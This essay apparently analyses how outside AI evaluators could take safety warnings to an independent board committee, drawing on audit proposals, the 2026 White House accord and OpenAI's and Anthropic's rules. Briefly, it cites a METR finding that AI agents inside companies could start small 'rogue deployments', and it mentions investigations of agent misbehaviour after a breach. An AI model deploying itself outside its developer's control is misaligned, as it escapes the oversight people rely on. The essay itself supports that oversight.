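A committee or trust would be a dependable recipient if outside evaluators had a right to reach it in their own words and it had to answer them. Researchers have proposed most parts of this arrangement, largely borrowing from corporate auditing. Six companies endorsed some of it at the White House in September 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted all of it.

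### Information that management didn't write

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worries that executives may tell part-time directors only what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a remedy that banks and most large listed companies already use, an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. When the executive in charge of risk tells directors how dangerous a model is, the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that account, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

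Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit team when he wrote. He suggests that such a team could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers and take their cases to the board. Outside evaluators could use the same contact, and the team could check whether staff had summarised the evaluators' results fairly. But Schuett warns that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He therefore regards outside auditors and red-teamers as an important complement.

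A follow-up, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), considers how a developer could staff the team while preserving both secrecy and independence. It leaves the division of work among internal auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and boards to future research.

### Six conditions

Together, the proposals suggest six conditions for a body that outside evaluators could rely on. No author lists all six, and some were writing about auditors or ethics panels.

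The first condition is a named recipient. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) concluded in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company's ethics advisory panel could reduce risk more easily if it had a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to a committee dedicated to risk. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, want developers to designate channels through which researchers can report many kinds of harm. Evaluators need to know in advance whom to contact, because they may have only three days left before a launch.

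Second, the body should receive the evaluator's own text. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and the relevant executives receive an auditor's full report, as is normal in other industries. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about redactions, an arbitrator would decide.

Schuett notes that directors who receive separate reports from many reviewers can suffer "assurance fatigue", so he recommends combined reports where appropriate. If management combined them, the evaluator would again depend on management to pass on its warning. Internal auditors could combine them instead and attach the evaluator's original report.

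A third condition is that evaluators have the right to meet the body without management present. Schuett's independence requirement implies this for internal auditors, and the New York Stock Exchange explicitly requires a listed company's audit committee to meet periodically with the outside auditors alone. In a private meeting, a director could ask an AI evaluator whether the company had cut its testing time, and the evaluator could answer out of earshot of the managers who might hire it again.

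The body must also be able to meet quickly. Schuett and colleagues point out that a panel that can meet only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, gives eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and two days' notice of remote ones. It can waive the two days in an imminent emergency. A safety committee with similar rules could just about meet before the launch.

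The fourth condition is a written reply by a deadline. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to preliminary findings, with its responses put on the record. Disputes would go to a process such as arbitration that doesn't delay the audit. This would get a reply from the company, but not necessarily from its board, and Brundage and colleagues set no deadline.

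Under US securities law, an outside auditor who finds a serious illegal act that senior management fails to deal with must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the regulator within another business day. AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator, but a developer could voluntarily set a deadline for its own committee. The committee could promise to reply within two working days, stating whether it had read the report and whether the launch would wait.

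Fifth, the body needs technical help that it controls. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics panel could hire specialists or ask someone from the technical safety team to interpret an outside audit. They also prefer indirect funding, because a company that pays a panel directly can use the money as leverage. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance, and the board's annual budget is about $20 million.

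The last condition is that evaluators are protected from losing access. Brundage and colleagues argue that paying an auditor the same fee whatever it finds is not enough, since the auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable results. They recommend standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for lenient auditors, and public promises not to retaliate against researchers who find vulnerabilities. They also want narrow legal protection for testing in good faith, because a small auditor might fear a lawsuit over a finding that lowered a developer's share price.

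A contract that runs well beyond the next launch would probably protect an evaluator better than a promise not to retaliate, which is hard to enforce.

### Investigations after an incident

These conditions mainly suit warnings given before harm occurs. In July 2026, METR proposed rules for the period after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that METR wants developers to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by AI agents, and independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would interview staff and read complete transcripts. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

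METR also proposes that investigators ask whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. OpenAI excluded that question from the Hugging Face investigation. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but METR suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The proposal, as The Decoder describes it, covers what investigators should see but not who should receive their report. A safety committee could hire the investigators itself. Since 2002, US law has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports directly to the committee. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have chosen the questions that METR investigated at the company.

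Some critics want investigations that don't depend on the company's consent. Two of them, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel people to hand over evidence. Such a body would help most after an accident, but an evaluator trying to stop a launch would still need someone at the company to listen.

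### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The wording that appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

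1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
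4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the work and ensures that the company fixes the problems. It receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators.

The outside auditor's reports are therefore supposed to reach directors. This is the closest the industry has come to naming a recipient, and it goes further than OpenAI's or Anthropic's written policies. But the accord does not give the auditor a right to a meeting, set a deadline for a reply or require the reports to arrive unedited. Moreover, the auditor's task is to check the company's controls, so an evaluator that thinks a particular model is too dangerous to release might have trouble fitting its warning into that task, although the fourth layer refers to "evaluators" as well as auditors.

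The accord is voluntary, has no penalties for companies that fail to comply and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. That seems plausible if the company never appoints a promised committee, but less so if the committee exists and ignores an auditor's warning. Either case would probably take far longer than the days before a launch.

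Cato, a libertarian think tank, also welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors without government licensing. That freedom would let a developer replace an auditor whose reports its managers disliked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common testing method, so the next auditor might use an easier test.

It is unclear whether any signatory has formally designated a committee in response to the accord. OpenAI's SSC is an obvious candidate, although it belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the board of the company that develops the models. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in October 2026 but did not disclose whether outside auditors report to it. Alphabet's AGI Futures Council includes senior managers, so it would not count as independent. It is unclear which directors would do the job at Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

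### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In 2026 Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. KTVU's brief description does not cover who must receive the auditor's findings. It is unconfirmed whether this law, or the audit law California signed the same year, requires the findings to reach the developer's board, so an evaluator should check the statutes before relying on either. California's earlier law, SB 53, requires large developers to let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. That duty does not cover warnings from outside evaluators, and a quarterly summary could arrive long after a launch.

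### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules against the conditions

The table compares the six conditions with each company's published rules as of late 2026. The best entries in OpenAI's column come from Transluce's agreement.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The compliance team, which may tell the SSC. Transluce can take disputes over its working conditions to the SSC itself | None for an outside evaluator's urgent warning |
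| Meeting without management | No general right | No general right |
| Evaluator's own text | The SSC receives Transluce's full findings, but has no general right to other evaluators' reports | Outside reviewers may publish their comments on Risk Reports, but management need not forward other outside feedback |
| Written reply by a deadline | No | No |
| Technical help for the body | The company must provide staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs | Trustees can request resources |
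| Protection from losing access | A ban on retaliation against people providing services, but no promise of future work | A ban on retaliation that covers some outsiders, but no promise of future work |

The overseers at both companies can ask for information, but evaluators have far fewer rights to be heard. The system therefore works only if a director or trustee already suspects there is something to ask about.

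Each company could close much of this gap with small changes. OpenAI could extend Transluce's terms to every evaluator that tests an unreleased model, and state that those terms cover warnings about the model itself. Anthropic could restore its 2025 rule that outside feedback goes to the board and the trust before deployment, and give evaluators an address for the trustees. None of these changes would force a company to delay a model. A deadline for replies would be a bigger commitment, because the committee would have to take a position that an evaluator could later cite.

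### Would it work?

A committee of part-time directors can respond usefully to a warning without settling the technical dispute behind it. Most directors would have no idea which of METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol to believe, but they could find out whether the evaluator had the time and access that the company promised, whether management's summary matches the report, and what another week of testing would show. They could also ask a specialist for a second opinion. The directors' lack of technical expertise is a serious problem if the committee has no staff of its own, which is a reason to give it staff.

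Managers might also tell evaluators less if evaluators had a direct route to such a body. Schuett expects some executives and researchers to resist internal auditors who might discover flaws in their work, particularly if the executives could be personally liable. Outside evaluators could provoke the same reaction, and OpenAI's staff already have a reason for caution after the October dismissals. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Withholding evidence would then count against the company, provided that the auditor knew the evidence existed.

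There is some evidence that developers will accept more independent scrutiny without restricting access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations. METR then published the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", though not very robust ones. However, the companies had volunteered, and no launch depended on the result. A developer might allow less access and independence if the same report could go to a committee deciding whether to halt a model.

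The risk of false comfort is harder to address. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics panel to catch mistakes. They also describe how a company can mislead such a panel without lying, by delaying information or burying the important part in a long document. Regulators and customers might also relax their scrutiny, because a developer with a safety committee looks safer than one without.

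In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. The board had failed to influence the decision, but the resignations at least made that public. Members of an AI developer's safety committee could also resign, though their duty of confidentiality might stop them from explaining why. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining several sources of information and cross-checking the important claims. For a safety committee, evaluators' own reports would be one of the few sources that management had not written.

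Finally, the evaluator may be wrong or have its own interests. A non-profit might exaggerate a danger to attract donors, and a commercial firm might play one down to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they assess, that audit firms avoid depending heavily on one client, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors would find it difficult to stay under that limit because they have only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body to accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

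Letting evaluators take warnings to a committee doesn't give them a veto. A mistaken warning might take up an afternoon of the directors' time and delay the company by a few days, which is a modest loss when the dispute concerns biological weapons. But if evaluators take every disagreement to the committee, directors will receive alarms every week and stop reading them carefully. Transluce's agreement guards against this by requiring it to go to its contact at OpenAI first. For an urgent safety warning, that step would need a time limit of perhaps a day, because otherwise the contact could use up the time left before the launch by promising to look into it.
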